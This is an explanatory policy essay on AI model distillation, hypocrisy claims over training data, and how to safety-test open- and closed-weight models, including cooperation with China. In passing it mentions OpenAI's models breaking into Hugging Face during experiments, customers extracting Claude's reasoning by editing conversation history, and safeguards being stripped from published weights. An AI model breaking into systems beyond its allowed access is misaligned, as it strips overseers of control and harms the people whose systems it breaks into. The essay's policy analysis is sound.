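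Zuckerberg answers that all AI models derive from human knowledge, and that "you can learn from anything you can observe". This is too broad as a general rule, since anyone may learn to write by reading novels, but not by breaking into a publisher's office to read the manuscripts. A company that distills another company's model also does more than observe, because it asks that model for millions of answers chosen to train its own.

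Meta, too, has not consistently followed the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Its early Llama licences banned using Llama's outputs to train other language models, and later ones allow it only if developers follow Meta's naming rule. By the principle, people should be free to learn from Llama's answers without asking Meta or advertising its product.

Amodei objects mainly on security grounds. He believes distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier despite their shortage of chips, a concern that applies whether or not anyone owns a model's answers. The House chairs added that copies made without permission might lack the original model's safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

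It is unclear how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as saying that the model's performance can't "be explained away by distillation", and reports that Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's effect. There is some reason to doubt Fable 5's role in particular, because the June shutdown meant Moonshot could have had less than three weeks of ordinary access to it before announcing Kimi K3. Moonshot could still have distilled earlier Claude models, or used Fable for the last stage of training.

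Critics also call Anthropic hypocritical, because it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Before the settlement, a judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was lawful but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Authors sued Meta over similar conduct, but another judge ruled for Meta that year because the plaintiffs had not shown enough evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. Mishcon de Reya said a sector that took other people's work without permission needs to explain why it objects when others take its outputs.

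Anthropic could have been wrong about the books and right about its competitors' distillation, so hypocrisy doesn't make distillation fair. But a fair rule should apply to both cases. Training on books without permission and unauthorised distillation are both wrong if developers need permission to learn from someone's work, and both acceptable if they don't.

A middle position would let developers learn from material they obtained honestly, but forbid piracy, fake accounts and broken agreements. This seems the most defensible rule, and is close to what both the July letter and the White House proposed. Anthropic could enforce it partly by making copying harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped customers from editing their conversation history in ways that helped them extract Claude's reasoning.

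### Can one test be fair to open and closed models?

Amodei wants open and closed models to meet the same requirement, but, as with Meta's framework, a single test could allow a model's closed release and block its open one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator approves a model only if it completes no more than 10% of a set of dangerous biology tasks. A new model completes 60% without safeguards and 3% with its provider's filters, so the closed version passes. The open version fails because testers have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards once the weights are published.

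It seems fair to test each model in the form in which people will be able to use it, although open-weight developers might object that this is a disguised ban, and for the most dangerous models it could amount to one. Tests of closed models would have to be equally realistic. Testers should try to get around the filters and check how well the company protects its weights and controls the model during its own experiments. Testing only what ordinary customers could do would not have revealed the danger of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face.

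Testing also costs proportionally more for small developers. If a thorough test costs $5 million, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Exempting models below a capability threshold solves much of this problem, since most small developers don't build frontier models. Mishcon de Reya called such thresholds the right structure but said AI labs should not set them alone, because a large lab could benefit from a threshold low enough to burden its smaller competitors.

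The exemption would not settle what to do about modified models. A university might download a model that passed the test and fine-tune it on virology papers for a few thousand dollars. It probably wouldn't share the result if it had to pay for a full test first, but without that requirement, someone else could publish a dangerous version untested. A public agency could pay for the tests and re-examine only modifications that seem likely to add dangerous abilities. Taxpayers would then pay, which is reasonable if the tests mainly protect the public.

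Developers worry about delay as well as money. Zuckerberg argued that delaying American models by even a month could make the country lose its lead. He would rather labs gave the government unfinished versions during training, so that it can find and repair weaknesses before release. This works better for closed models, because the provider can still correct a problem after launch. Open weights can't be recalled once released, and the finished model may have abilities that the unfinished version lacked. Early access followed by a short test of the finished model would reduce the delay without relying entirely on the unfinished version.

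### When a foreign developer declines

Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. If Moonshot refused, the American government could still test its models by paying for access or downloading the weights. But, as with the British and American tests of Kimi K3, testing would not give the American government power to stop a release.

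The United States could forbid American companies to use or host untested models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban on downloadable weights as nearly impossible to enforce. Large hosting companies would probably comply, since officials can easily find them, but people running a model privately could ignore the rule. The Entity List has not been a barrier either. Zhipu was already on it when Hugging Face's staff used the company's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion.

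A test that applied only to American developers could make matters worse. The best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by nearly three months, so holding it back would do little to keep dangerous abilities from the public and would give businesses another reason to choose Chinese models. The test would matter more if an American company wanted to publish a model far more capable than any other open model. Leaving open models out of the rules also has a drawback. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the August framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese developers.

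China may have its own reasons to cooperate. Uren doubted that its government would long tolerate companies publishing powerful hacking tools with safeguards that anyone can remove, and noted reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of open-weight models. Two Chinese developers have already taken some precautions. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking.

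Amodei thought limited cooperation with China on biological weapons might be possible, because China also has an interest in preventing them. An agreement under which each government tested its own companies' models for that one danger would be easier to reach than a general licensing system. Compliance would also be easier to check for open models than for closed ones, since either government could download the published weights and repeat the other's tests. But if the original tests had missed something, the other government would find out only after the weights were public.
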